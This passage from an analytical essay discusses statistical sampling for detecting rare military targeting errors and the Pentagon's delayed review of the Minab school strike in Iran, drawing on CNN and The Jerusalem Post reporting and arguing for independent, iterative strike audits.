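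Measuring rare errors also takes many assessments. Suppose investigators checked the sites of 50 randomly chosen strikes a day and found no mistaken targets. After the first day, the true error rate could still be as high as about 6%. After 38 days and 1,900 sites, the upper limit would be about 0.16%, provided the process had stayed much the same.

The largest obstacle may be the institution's reluctance to investigate. The military normally reviews a notable strike in three stages, and it finished the first two within a week of the Minab strike. As of early July, it had not ordered the third, in which analysts study all the available intelligence. CNN's sources said that Central Command had also shared what investigators learned from interviews with only a handful of officers, although commanders still launching strikes could have used it to avoid similar mistakes. An American official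 disputed the criticism, telling CNN that an independent investigation was meant to replace the third stage and needed more time because the failures went back years.

According to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*, one source told CNN that another reason for the missing review was that the Pentagon wanted to avoid a repeat of 2025. That year, the Defense Intelligence Agency assessed American strikes on Iran's nuclear sites, and its findings contradicted Trump's claim that the strikes had "obliterated" the programme. The agency's director later lost his job. This is one person's account, but any organisation that assesses its own errors has a similar incentive.

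Iterative assessment would work better if someone outside the chain of command chose which strikes to check and had a right to see the footage and records. Commanders would also need the practical lessons immediately, before investigators had decided who was at fault. One of CNN's sources said officials "knew within days" that old information had caused the Minab strike. That was early enough to stop using every other target record marked as out of date in the databases.
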